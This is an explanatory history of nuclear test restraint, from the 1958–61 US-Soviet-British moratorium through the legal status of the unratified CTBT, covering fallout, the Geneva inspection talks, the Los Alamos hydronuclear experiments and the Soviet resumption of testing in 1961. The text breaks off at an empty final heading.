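# Nuclear testing restraint, from the 1958 moratorium to the unratified Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

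## What are nuclear tests for, and what forms can a promise not to test take?

A nuclear test is an explosion that releases nuclear energy, set off to develop, check or study a weapon. The United States carried out the first, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Eight states have since brought the total to more than 2,000, and the last known test was North Korea's, in September 2017. No treaty in force forbids every test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would, but it opened for signature in 1996 and still lacks ratifications it needs to enter into force. An earlier halt to testing, from 1958 to 1961, was also made without a treaty.

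Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to start testing again. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the General Assembly that any resumption would "erode decades of restraint" and could prompt others to test (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

### The explosion and its yield

Every nuclear weapon begins with fission. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small piece of metal, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. A weapon uses chemical explosives to squeeze the metal, or to drive pieces of it together, until each fission causes more than one further fission. The reaction then grows so fast that it is over in about a millionth of a second. A thermonuclear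 weapon, or hydrogen bomb, adds a second stage, in which radiation from the fission explosion compresses and heats a separate package of hydrogen isotopes until their nuclei fuse, which releases far more energy.

Yield is the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions). According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, TNT releases between 900 and 1,100 calories per gram and a "ton" could mean three different weights, so the wartime bomb project defined the kiloton as a trillion calories. Trinity yielded 21 kilotons. In November 1952, the first large US thermonuclear device yielded 10,400 kilotons, and two weeks later the largest pure fission device the country ever tested yielded 500 kilotons.

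Some nuclear tests produce little or no nuclear yield. In safety experiments, weapons designers set off a device's chemical explosive, as an accident might, to see whether a nuclear yield followed. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the official catalogue, includes some of these experiments with a yield equivalent to one gram of TNT and others with none. Its largest entry is 15 megatons, about fifteen trillion times the one-gram yield. Anyone drafting a ban has to decide how much yield makes an explosion a nuclear test.

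### What states learn from tests

Tests have four main uses:

- Developing designs. Most test devices were experimental, built to answer a physics question with as little material as possible, and few of them would have made a usable weapon.
- Proving finished weapons. The three American shots at Enewetak Atoll in 1948 were proof tests of new bomb designs.
- Studying effects. In 1946 the US military anchored more than 90 ships at Bikini Atoll and exploded two bombs among them. In a 1972 test the radiation from an underground explosion travelled 2,000 feet down a pipe to reach military equipment in a chamber at the far end.
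- Checking reliability, which means confirming that warheads already in the arsenal still work.

The Department of Energy classifies American nuclear explosions by main purpose. Of 1,149 individual detonations, it lists 890 as "weapons related", 100 as effects tests and 88 as safety experiments. Most of the rest were joint tests with Britain or trials of peaceful uses such as digging canals. The catalogue has no category for reliability, so it does not show how many tests only checked old warheads, but the great majority of testing was for new designs and effects.

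A state can build a simple fission bomb without testing it, though it will not know the yield with any certainty. Most specialists think compact missile warheads do need testing. A halt therefore restricts a state that still wants new kinds of weapon more than one that is content with its arsenal. A state content with its arsenal worries mainly about whether its weapons remain reliable, which the American laboratories now try to determine by computation and experiment.

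### Above ground and below

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Testing 101* (2022) distinguishes tests in the atmosphere, in the upper atmosphere (above 30 kilometres), under water and underground. The public cared mainly about whether a test was underground, because of fallout. An explosion near the surface draws soil or coral up into the fireball, and radioactive fission products condense onto the particles. The wind then carries the particles until they settle or rain brings them down.

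For an underground test, engineers lower the device down a deep shaft or place it in a tunnel, then plug the opening. The explosion vaporises the rock around it, and the rock above is meant to hold the radioactive material in. The United States first managed this in September 1957, with a 1.7-kiloton shot 900 feet inside a Nevada mesa. Containment sometimes failed, as in the Baneberry test of 1970, which leaked 6.7 million curies (a unit of radioactivity). Testers tightened their practice afterwards. By the Office of Technology Assessment's count, all American underground tests between 1971 and 1988 released about 54,000 curies in total, whereas a single one-kiloton explosion above ground would release ten million.

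### Fallout becomes a public issue

Bravo, a thermonuclear test at Bikini on 1 March 1954 (28 February in Washington), made fallout notorious. It yielded 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The testers had expected about six megatons according to the Office of Technology Assessment, or eight according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. The weather forecast was also wrong, and the fallout drifted further east than planned. A military analysis that May found that a bomb of this size could contaminate some 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to life.

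People lived in the path of Bravo's fallout. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* records the evacuation of more than 230 people from three atolls in the Marshall Islands, one of which, Rongelap, became uninhabitable. A Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, had also strayed under the cloud, and all 23 of its crew got radiation sickness. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the radio operator's death to hepatitis, probably from the many blood transfusions he needed, while Burr and Montford write only that radiation certainly played a part. On either account, he would not have been in hospital without Bravo. The US Atomic Energy Commission at first called the test "routine", according to the history-of-science magazine Distillations, but by then the story was on the front pages in Tokyo.

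Bravo hurt people near the test site, but strontium-90 made fallout a concern for everyone. This fission product behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from soil to grass to milk and ends up in bone. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1989 that all people have carried some of it in their skeletons since the big thermonuclear tests. How much harm such small doses do is still disputed. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by US health agencies that tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

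The pace of testing rose, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission kept denying any harm to health, even as its internal studies raised doubts about strontium in food. President Eisenhower saw the damage to his country's reputation early. In May 1954, when his National Security Council was discussing whether to accept a moratorium, he told it, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

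Fallout gave the campaign against testing its mass support, but it was an argument only against testing in the open air. A government could answer it by moving its tests underground.

### Who has tested

The counts in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025). The atmospheric column takes in underwater shots too.

| State | Atmospheric | Underground | Total | First test | Last test |
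|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1,030 | July 1945 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 219 | 496 | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 24 | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 6 | October 2006 | September 2017 |
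| India | 0 | 3 | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 |
| All states | 528 | 1,528 | 2,056 | | |

The United States and the Soviet Union account for 85 per cent of the total. Other lists differ slightly. The Department of Energy counts 1,054 American tests because it includes 24 joint tests with Britain that the table attributes to Britain. The table counts almost simultaneous explosions at one site as a single test, so Pakistan's five on 28 May 1998 appear as one. It also leaves out the "Vela incident" of 1979, which no government has officially declared a test. The Arms Control Association notes strong evidence that it was a test, probably by Israel with South African help.

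### Forms of promise

A moratorium is a declared suspension of testing that no treaty in force requires. In its simplest form, a government unilaterally announces that it will stop testing. Governments tend to treat such announcements as policy that they can change with another announcement, but international law can be stricter. Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a public declaration that shows a will to be bound may create a legal obligation on which other states can rely, though it imposes no duty on those states. In the leading case, the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had bound itself when its president and ministers said publicly that they would end atmospheric testing in the Pacific. The extent of the obligation depends on the wording, so a promise to stop for one year binds for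 one year at most.

A conditional pledge is a promise not to test for as long as named others do not. In the 1958 halt, the Soviet Union promised not to test as long as the Western powers did not. A state needs no procedure to leave such a pledge, because it lapses once one of the named states tests. The pledge is therefore only as reliable as each side's knowledge of what the other is doing, and an accusation of secret testing can be used to justify leaving even if nobody can prove it. President Trump has threatened to test "on an equal basis" after US accusations that China and Russia conducted very small nuclear explosions. Both countries deny this, and according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), nobody has independently confirmed the explosions.

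Signing a treaty is usually the first step toward joining it, and it creates a limited duty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The Office of Technology Assessment applied this rule to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. Neither side had ratified the treaty by 1989, but neither had renounced it, so in the Office's view both had to respect it. The Department of Energy calls the CTBT "not legally binding" because the United States has signed but not ratified it. These positions are largely compatible. The United States is not bound by the CTBT's detailed obligations, but a full-scale explosion would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of a test ban, though the case of a very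 small one is more debatable.

Ratification is a state's final consent to be bound by a treaty, given after signature and often after a vote in its legislature. The United Nations' *International Day against Nuclear Tests* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications for the CTBT, but the treaty cannot enter into force until every state in a named group ratifies it, and nine of them have not. Until they do, states that have ratified, including Britain and France, have only an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Under the Vienna Convention, that duty holds for them only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and after thirty years a lawyer could argue that it has lapsed. A state can also withdraw its ratification, as Russia did in 2023 while leaving its signature in place.

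A treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. From then on, they must meet all its obligations and can leave only under its withdrawal terms. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which confined its members to underground tests, lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A treaty in force does not bind states that haven't joined it. China never joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and carried out all 23 of its atmospheric tests after the treaty had taken effect.

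### Main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first nuclear test |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet test |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo, the largest American test |
| 31 October 1958 | Test ban talks open in Geneva; the first halt begins |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing; the first halt ends |
| 5 August 1963 | Signature of the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 3 July 1974 | Signature of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
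| 1991–1992 | Moscow, then Washington, declares a moratorium; the second halt begins |
| 24 September 1996 | The CTBT opens for signature, two months after China's last test |
| May 1998 | India and Pakistan test |
| 3 September 2017 | North Korea's sixth test, the most recent by any state |
| 2023 | Russia withdraws its ratification of the CTBT |

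## What did the three nuclear powers promise in 1958?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each announced their own terms for halting nuclear tests and never signed a joint moratorium. The American and Soviet terms changed several times before the halt ended. Britain largely followed the American statements.

| Date | Government | Promise | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | Soviet Union | To stop all tests | Free to resume if the other nuclear powers go on testing |
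| 22 August 1958 | United States | To stop for one year from the start of talks | Off if the Soviet Union resumes |
| 7 November 1958 | United States | To continue the suspension "for the time being" | No longer under any obligation |
| August 1959 | United States | To extend the suspension by two months | Ends on 31 December 1959 |
| 28 August 1959 | Soviet Union | Not to test | Ends if the Western powers test |
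| 29 December 1959 | United States | To announce any new tests in advance | Otherwise free to resume |

### The offers of 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed an end to all Soviet tests. Four days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev (1958), explained the decision to the Chinese premier in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*. He wrote that fallout was harming people's health and that a ban would be easier to agree while only three countries had the bomb. He added that the Soviet Union would no longer be bound if the other two kept testing, and complained that the West had turned down earlier Soviet offers of a temporary halt. The Australian prime minister, Menzies, later recalled in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that in August 1957 the West had itself proposed a two-year suspension, during which the powers would work out a system of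 inspection.

The American government answered at once that the Soviet move gave no assurance against cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958). The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a digest of the official records, describes months of private argument within the government. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a halt because it would stop work on smaller, "cleaner" warheads and because they knew of no certain way to catch secret Soviet tests. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet announcement was propaganda but warned that ignoring it would leave the United States "without friends and allies".

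President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, put off the decision and agreed with Khrushchev to ask scientists first whether anyone could police a ban. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. Burr and Montford describe the four kinds of evidence the experts studied: radioactive debris in the air, sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. The Conference of Experts concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Its report left unclear who would staff the posts and how the organisation running them would decide whether a suspicious event needed an on-site inspection.

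Eisenhower considered the report a good enough basis for negotiation. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered on 22 August to open talks by 31 October and to withhold American tests for one year from the start of the talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Any longer suspension would have to be part of a treaty and be renewed each year. Each renewal would require a working inspection system and "satisfactory progress" on wider disarmament, so the United States would have had a chance to leave every year.

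Britain made a parallel offer the same day. It had not wanted to stop testing before it had an adequate arsenal, and Congress eased that worry in 1958 by amending the law to let the United States share weapon information with Britain.

Khrushchev replied on 30 August in an interview with the newspaper Pravda, which Arkadev (1958) passed to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. He accepted the date, proposed Geneva as the place and suggested limiting the talks to two or three weeks. They lasted until January 1962 and took 353 meetings, by Time's count. Khrushchev called a one-year suspension meaningless because preparing the next series of tests took a year anyway. He also declared that the West had released the Soviet Union from its promise of March. The United States had set off more than thirty explosions between late April and late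 July, and Britain had begun a new series on the day of its offer. Soviet testing resumed in late September, less than six months after his own halt began.

### Testing up to the deadline, and past it

All three countries tested in September and October. The American shots in Nevada were mostly safety tests, but some of the underground ones also produced seismic records that complicated the talks for the next year. On the day the talks opened, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Sobolev (1958), forwarded a statement from his government in *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*. It counted some fifty American explosions since March. The Soviet government rejected the one-year suspension and claimed the right, until the three powers agreed on a permanent ban, to match each Western test since March with one of its own.

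When the American and British suspensions began on 31 October, the Soviet Union had promised nothing. Its UN delegates had also opposed a resolution on suspending tests because, according to the United Nations record, it did not demand an immediate, unconditional and permanent end to testing. The Soviet Union conducted two more tests in the first days of November.

The Soviet tests broke the condition in Eisenhower's offer within a week. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said that the tests relieved the United States "from any obligation". He nevertheless continued the suspension "for the time being", but said he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop as well. By then the Soviet Union had already stopped, and it did not test again for almost three years.

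The American suspension was therefore voluntary from its second week. Eisenhower could have ended it over the Soviet tests in November, as his own wording allowed. By waiting, he gave the Soviet government time to stop testing without having to accept the one-year offer it had just publicly rejected.

In 1959 the promises became firmer for a while. The United States extended its suspension from 31 October to 31 December. On 28 August the Soviet government resolved not to test "if the Western Powers do not resume tests", as translated in a New Zealand newspaper, The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). The pledge had no end date and did not require a treaty first. In China, Peking Review's *A Test of Good Faith* (1959) welcomed it as an "acid test" for Washington and London. It did create difficulty for the Americans, whose own promise was due to expire in four months.

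### The argument over inspection

The halt was supposed to give diplomats time to write a treaty. Their main difficulty was underground testing, because a distant seismograph may not show whether a tremor came from an explosion or an earthquake. The Americans wanted on-site inspections of suspicious events. Eisenhower also liked that inspections would open Soviet society to outside observers, which was much of what the Soviet government disliked about them. Soviet negotiators wanted what amounted to a veto over each inspection, and control posts staffed mainly by the host country.

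The Geneva experts had judged underground detection largely from a single explosion. When American scientists studied the October 1958 tests, they concluded that the control posts would detect explosions with the promised confidence only at 20 kilotons and above, instead of five. Burr and Montford write that the new data exaggerated the problem, but the negotiators could not have known that in 1959. The Soviets thought the Americans were taking back a report that both sides had signed.

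Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about the test ban. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to ban only atmospheric tests. Dulles saw "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviets would accept the necessary controls, and preferred to keep quiet about the new data and let them take the blame if the talks failed over the veto. Eisenhower still wanted a complete ban. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation With President Eisenhower* records a meeting in which Dulles raised the U.S. condition linking a test ban to general disarmament. The West had dropped that condition by March 1959.

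In April, Eisenhower (1959) offered a way around the veto in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*. The powers could begin by banning tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, which needed no automatic on-site inspection, and deal with underground and space tests later. The Soviet government would not accept a ban in stages, and until the autumn it refused to discuss the new seismic data.

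Meanwhile, American critics of a ban had developed the theory of decoupling, which held that setting off a bomb inside a very large underground cavity would muffle its shock, so that a large explosion might look like a small one. James Fisk, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who led the American scientists at Geneva, at first found the idea "bizarre" but came to think it feasible in a salt dome. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, estimated that the cavity would cost $20–50 million. He compared the idea to testing behind the moon, which was also possible, and doubted that anyone would go to the trouble.

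The scientists met again in Geneva from 25 November to mid-December 1959 and could not agree on which tremors should qualify for inspection. The American criteria would have covered about 90 per cent of the events the posts detected, or thousands of events. The Soviet experts would have allowed inspection only of highly suspicious events, such as a tremor in a region without earthquakes. The two delegations wrote separate annexes to their report, and the Soviet experts used theirs to attack the American scientists' integrity.

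### The American promise lapses

The talks were therefore deadlocked as the American suspension of testing neared its end, and ministers had to decide what would follow. At a meeting on 1 December, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an official reported that the American ambassador to the UN had publicly disowned any "indefinite uncontrolled moratorium". The government did not want to stop testing permanently without inspection, but it did not want to resume testing either.

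In mid-December, with Eisenhower abroad, Vice President Richard Nixon called the senior officials together. The minutes, published as the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, show that they thought they had little room to resume testing. Nixon expected the president to come home as a sort of international "prince of peace" who could not order tests within sixty days or so unless the Soviets did something egregious. Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles as secretary of state, wanted to continue the moratorium privately "on a week-to-week basis" while saying publicly that the United States had no present intention of testing but reserved the right to do so. Nixon worried that repeated weekly extensions would make the moratorium permanent.

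Several people at the meeting wanted to test. McCone reported that about 80 per cent of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted to start right after 1 January. But Kistiakowsky cited an expert panel that saw no need for immediate tests to complete the weapons then in development, apart from some urgent safety questions. When the attorney general asked whether the Soviets were testing underground, the CIA director, Allen Dulles, said there was no evidence of it at all. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, complained that there was always some reason to wait. He said Khrushchev's visit and Eisenhower's trip had already delayed the safety experiments, and two summits, a presidential visit to the Soviet Union and an American election lay ahead.

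The officials met again the day before they saw Eisenhower. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saying the Chiefs had always thought that "once tests were stopped we would never be able to resume them." Gordon Gray, the president's security assistant, suggested renouncing atmospheric tests and keeping the right to test underground. Herter objected that this would give away the negotiators' bargaining power for nothing. He also expected Britain to break with the United States if American testing resumed.

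On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced that the suspension would expire at the end of the month. He said the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would not do so without announcing its intention in advance. He did not say how much notice he would give.

From 1 January 1960, that promise of notice was the only American undertaking left. The Soviet pledge of August still stood, but it was conditional on Western restraint, which the West no longer promised. Even so, neither side tested for another twenty months. According to the minutes, American officials held back because they feared world opinion, a quarrel with Britain and blame for wrecking the talks. These political concerns were much the same in January as they had been in December. None of the officials argued that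 the United States was obliged to refrain from testing, and legally it was not.

### Work in the laboratories

Eisenhower's statement also reserved the right to "laboratory-type experimentation", which covered the hydronuclear experiments that Los Alamos, the older of the two American weapons laboratories, was about to begin. Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, describe them from inside the laboratory. In these experiments, scientists set off a weapon's chemical explosive around far less uranium or plutonium than a nuclear explosion needs. Either no chain reaction sustains itself, or a very slight one releases a tiny amount of fission energy before the material flies apart.

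The experiments were about accidents. Designers of early fission bombs could keep the nuclear material apart from the explosive until it was needed. Newer warheads held both in one assembled unit, so they had to be "one-point safe", meaning that there should be no nuclear yield if a crash or fire set off the explosive at any single point. In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists reported that the result might depend critically on where the explosive was set off. This threw doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service the year before, and the military halted some production and restricted handling. Normally a nuclear test would have settled the question.

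Los Alamos instead fired shots in series, starting with so little nuclear material that no reaction could occur. Each later shot added a small amount, until instruments detected a reaction that multiplied but could not sustain itself. From this, the scientists judged how the real weapon would behave. They fired the first shot on 12 January 1960 and eight more by 11 February, all at the bottom of holes 50 to 100 feet deep. Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments, and Livermore, the other weapons laboratory, carried out a smaller number in Nevada. Most released very little or no fission energy. The largest at Los Alamos, in June 1961, released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. McCone had told Eisenhower that none would exceed the equivalent of one pound.

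Whether these experiments broke the moratorium depended on what counted as a test, and nobody had discussed such small experiments when the halt began. In the December meeting Gates asked whether any release of nuclear energy amounted to a weapon test. Herter was willing to call the shots experiments and go ahead. McCone objected that reporters would call them tests, which would be as useful to Soviet propaganda as a real resumption of testing. On 31 December the laboratory received a message that the president had approved and that this type of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

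Thorn and Westervelt defend that view by defining a nuclear explosion as one whose fission energy, gram for gram, is at least comparable to that of chemical explosive. Their definition is reasonable enough, but the United States applied its own definition in secret, and the Soviet government had no chance to accept or dispute it. Officials had a public announcement ready but never released it. Few people outside Los Alamos knew of the programme until Kistiakowsky mentioned it in his memoirs in 1976.

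The results were useful but limited. For one weapon, the laboratory could switch to a safer version because it had already tested that version at full yield before the halt. For another, the scientists could describe a safe design but could not learn its yield, so the weapon had to wait until testing resumed. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" under a moratorium. They were weapons scientists and had a stake in testing, but their example is real. When one of the modified bombs fell from a crashing B-52 at Palomares in Spain, its explosive detonated and scattered plutonium but produced no nuclear yield.

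### Readiness

The United States was meanwhile losing its ability to test quickly. After the suspension, it dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific, according to the foreword to the official history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985). Less than a year into the halt, much of the testing staff at Los Alamos had moved to other work. A State Department list of documents shows that Defence Secretary Neil McElroy recommended in September 1959 that underground tests resume, and the general in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission's military work did the same in October.

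The day after Eisenhower's statement, an American official, Bankhardt (1959), was already drafting a public reply to questions about how ready the country was to test. Even talking about readiness was awkward, because a visible effort to prepare would have looked like a decision to resume testing. But without such an effort, the freedom that Eisenhower had just claimed would be hard to use at short notice.

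Much less is known about Soviet work in these years. Vasily Emelyanov, the Soviet atomic energy chief, told McCone in 1959 that his country had carried out no underground tests and did not plan to. He added that Khrushchev had decided against developing tactical nuclear weapons, over the objections of the Soviet military.

### France tests

France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested twice more that year, in April and December. These tests broke no promise, because France had declared no moratorium and took no part in the three-power talks. Eisenhower had addressed his 1958 offer to nations "which have tested nuclear weapons", and France had not yet tested one.

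The General Assembly had called on France to give up its planned test, and the United States had voted against that resolution. The *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959) prepared Eisenhower to be asked whether he would now use his influence on the French. It suggested he answer that the United States could best serve the UN's wishes by working for success in Geneva.

The French tests did not end the halt, but they showed that the Soviet pledge was ambiguous. The Soviet Union had promised not to test as long as "the Western Powers" did not "resume" testing. France was a Western power and an ally of the United States, but it had no earlier tests to resume, so it was unclear whether its tests released the Soviet Union from the pledge. In 1960 Khrushchev did not claim that they had. McCone had a similar worry about China, which was also outside the talks and had ample room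 to test underground. American negotiators had drafted a treaty article to bring China in, but Herter saw no point in presenting it before the three powers had agreed among themselves.

### The near-agreement of spring 1960

Just before the December decision, Herter backed a compromise that Kistiakowsky had helped to shape. A treaty would ban all underground tests that produced a seismic signal above a fixed magnitude, and joint research would improve detection so that the limit could be lowered over time. The Americans chose magnitude because the two sides disagreed about how large a signal a given yield would produce. They proposed the compromise at Geneva early in 1960.

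In March the Soviet government said it would discuss such a treaty, with a limit at magnitude 4.75, if the powers also declared a moratorium on all smaller underground tests. The State Department's historians write that disagreement over these smaller tests destroyed hopes of a deal. Burr and Montford are more optimistic, writing that the negotiators had settled the outline, including the moratorium, and had left two questions for the leaders: how long the moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would accept. In both accounts the United States was willing to accept a moratorium of fixed length, so the remaining dispute over the moratorium was mostly about its length. The treaty would still have depended on an unverified promise not to conduct the tests that were hardest to detect.

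The leaders were to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. The negotiators lost their best opportunity, though an agreement was still far from complete. In August the Soviets offered three on-site inspections a year, while the Americans suggested 20.

The Geneva talks continued through the summer. It was an election year, and Congress resisted a plan to show American nuclear devices to Soviet scientists as part of the joint research. By mid-November Herter had concluded that the Soviets were waiting to see whether President-elect John F. Kennedy would offer better terms, and he called for a recess.

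## Why did the Soviet Union resume testing in 1961?

The Geneva talks reopened on 21 March 1961, two months into Kennedy's presidency, and soon stalled. As Ogle recounts, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, offered to accept fewer control posts on Soviet territory and to give East and West equal numbers on the commission that would run the inspections. His Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, withdrew his government's earlier consent to a single administrator. He wanted three, one from each bloc and one neutral, who would have to agree on every major step. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, later admitted that this "troika" implied a veto. In May the West said it could accept as few as 12 inspections a year instead of 20, but the Soviets stayed at three.

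Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June. Khrushchev said he would drop the troika only if the test ban became part of negotiations on complete disarmament. Kennedy objected that this would prolong the uninspected moratorium by several years.

### Preparations in Moscow and Washington

On 10 July Khrushchev called the leading Soviet weapon scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would soon resume. Among them was Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, who had come to oppose atmospheric tests because of fallout. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, an online biography on sakharov.space, describes the meeting largely from Sakharov's memoirs. Khrushchev had not asked for opinions, but Sakharov passed him a note. He argued that breaking the moratorium would give the Americans a chance to improve their weapons,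 and asked whether new tests would not do irreparable harm to the talks and to disarmament.

Khrushchev answered Sakharov at dinner, turning red as he spoke for half an hour or more. He said that the Soviet Union could not risk testing less than the United States, that its policy had to rest on strength, and that Sakharov should leave politics to the specialists. He said he would be "a jellyfish and not Chairman of the Soviet of Ministers" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov went back to work and directed the design of the largest bomb in the coming series.

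At the end of July Khrushchev gave a different account to John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. According to Ogle, Khrushchev said that his scientists were pressing him to test and that the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure, but that he had so far put off the decision. The scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb. He said he had cheered them by telling them that the United States would resume testing first, which would free them to test too. But he had already told them earlier that month that Soviet tests were going ahead.

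The first Soviet test came 53 days after the Kremlin meeting. That is very little time to organise a series of more than 40 tests, so some of the work had probably started earlier. In an address on 2 March 1962, released as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said the secret preparations had taken "many months" but gave no starting date.

The United States was also preparing to resume testing, though more hesitantly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged Kennedy in February to resume if the talks produced nothing, and a Gallup poll in July found Americans in favour by more than two to one. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky saw no urgent technical need to test and could not say whether the Soviets were testing in secret. In August Kennedy asked its members whether they would still favour testing if the Soviets were not doing so and American underground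 tests would lead them to resume in the atmosphere. Panofsky and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said no, but John Foster of Livermore said yes.

Kennedy decided in late July to prepare for tests "not earlier than 1962", according to Burr and Montford. A State Department list of documents records further steps in August. On the 7th, Kennedy approved "lifting laboratory experiments to one ton", presumably of TNT equivalent, from a limit of one pound under Eisenhower. The next day the White House asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby test plan, and on the 18th Dean wrote a memorandum on a possible announcement that testing would resume.

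In Nevada, the commission had been extending tunnels and planning test holes since June. It charged some of this work to Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting underground explosions. General Austin Betts, who ran the commission's weapons work, had warned in May that disclosing such preparations might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. But on 8 July reporters toured the site and wrote about two tunnel complexes designed for nuclear tests.

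### Berlin and the announcement

West Berlin lay inside East Germany but had American, British and French garrisons. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' occupation rights in the city. In mid-August East Germany closed most of the crossing points between the two halves of Berlin, and on 18 August Kennedy ordered reinforcements for the American garrison.

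Dean returned to Geneva and on 28 August proposed two new versions of a treaty, one of which could have banned underground tests of every size. The Soviet delegation immediately rejected both. The same day, Soviet radio warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. On 30 August the Soviet government announced that it would test. It blamed Western threats of war over the German treaty, pointed out that France had kept testing while the Soviet Union refrained, and called it an open secret that the United States was about to resume underground testing and was only waiting for a pretext.

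Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, recalled that the president's first words on hearing that the Soviet Union would resume testing were unprintable. Kennedy was angry with the Soviets for deceiving him and with himself for believing them.

American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost immediately on 1 September, and analysts guessed its yield at about 150 kilotons. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests without international inspection. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs, on 4 and 5 September, before replying. Kennedy ordered underground tests on the 5th. "What choice did we have? They had spit in our eye three times," he told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations. Khrushchev formally rejected the offer on the 9th.

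### The autumn series

Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet series had run for two months and included more than 40 tests, mostly in the atmosphere. The foreword to Ogle's history, written in 1985, counts 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton.

The largest bomb of the series, and the largest ever exploded, went off on 30 October over Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. Kennedy gave its yield as 58 megatons, the foreword to Ogle gives 63, and sakharov.space gives "more than 57". Burr and Montford use 50, the figure Khrushchev had announced beforehand. The full design would have yielded more than 100 megatons, but Sakharov halved it to reduce the contamination. Even so, the flash was visible 1,000 kilometres away and the seismic wave circled the globe three times.

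Most of the energy came from fusion, so the bomb produced less fallout than its size would suggest. But Sakharov had calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill up to 10,000 people over the next 5,000 years. By that estimate, this test might kill more than half a million.

The State Department learned of the planned Soviet explosion in mid-October and told its diplomats to attack it as "nuclear blackmail". It also told them not to condemn atmospheric testing so broadly that the United States could not conduct its own atmospheric tests. The UN General Assembly asked the Soviet Union to call off the explosion, but the Soviet Union went ahead.

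### Weighing the explanations

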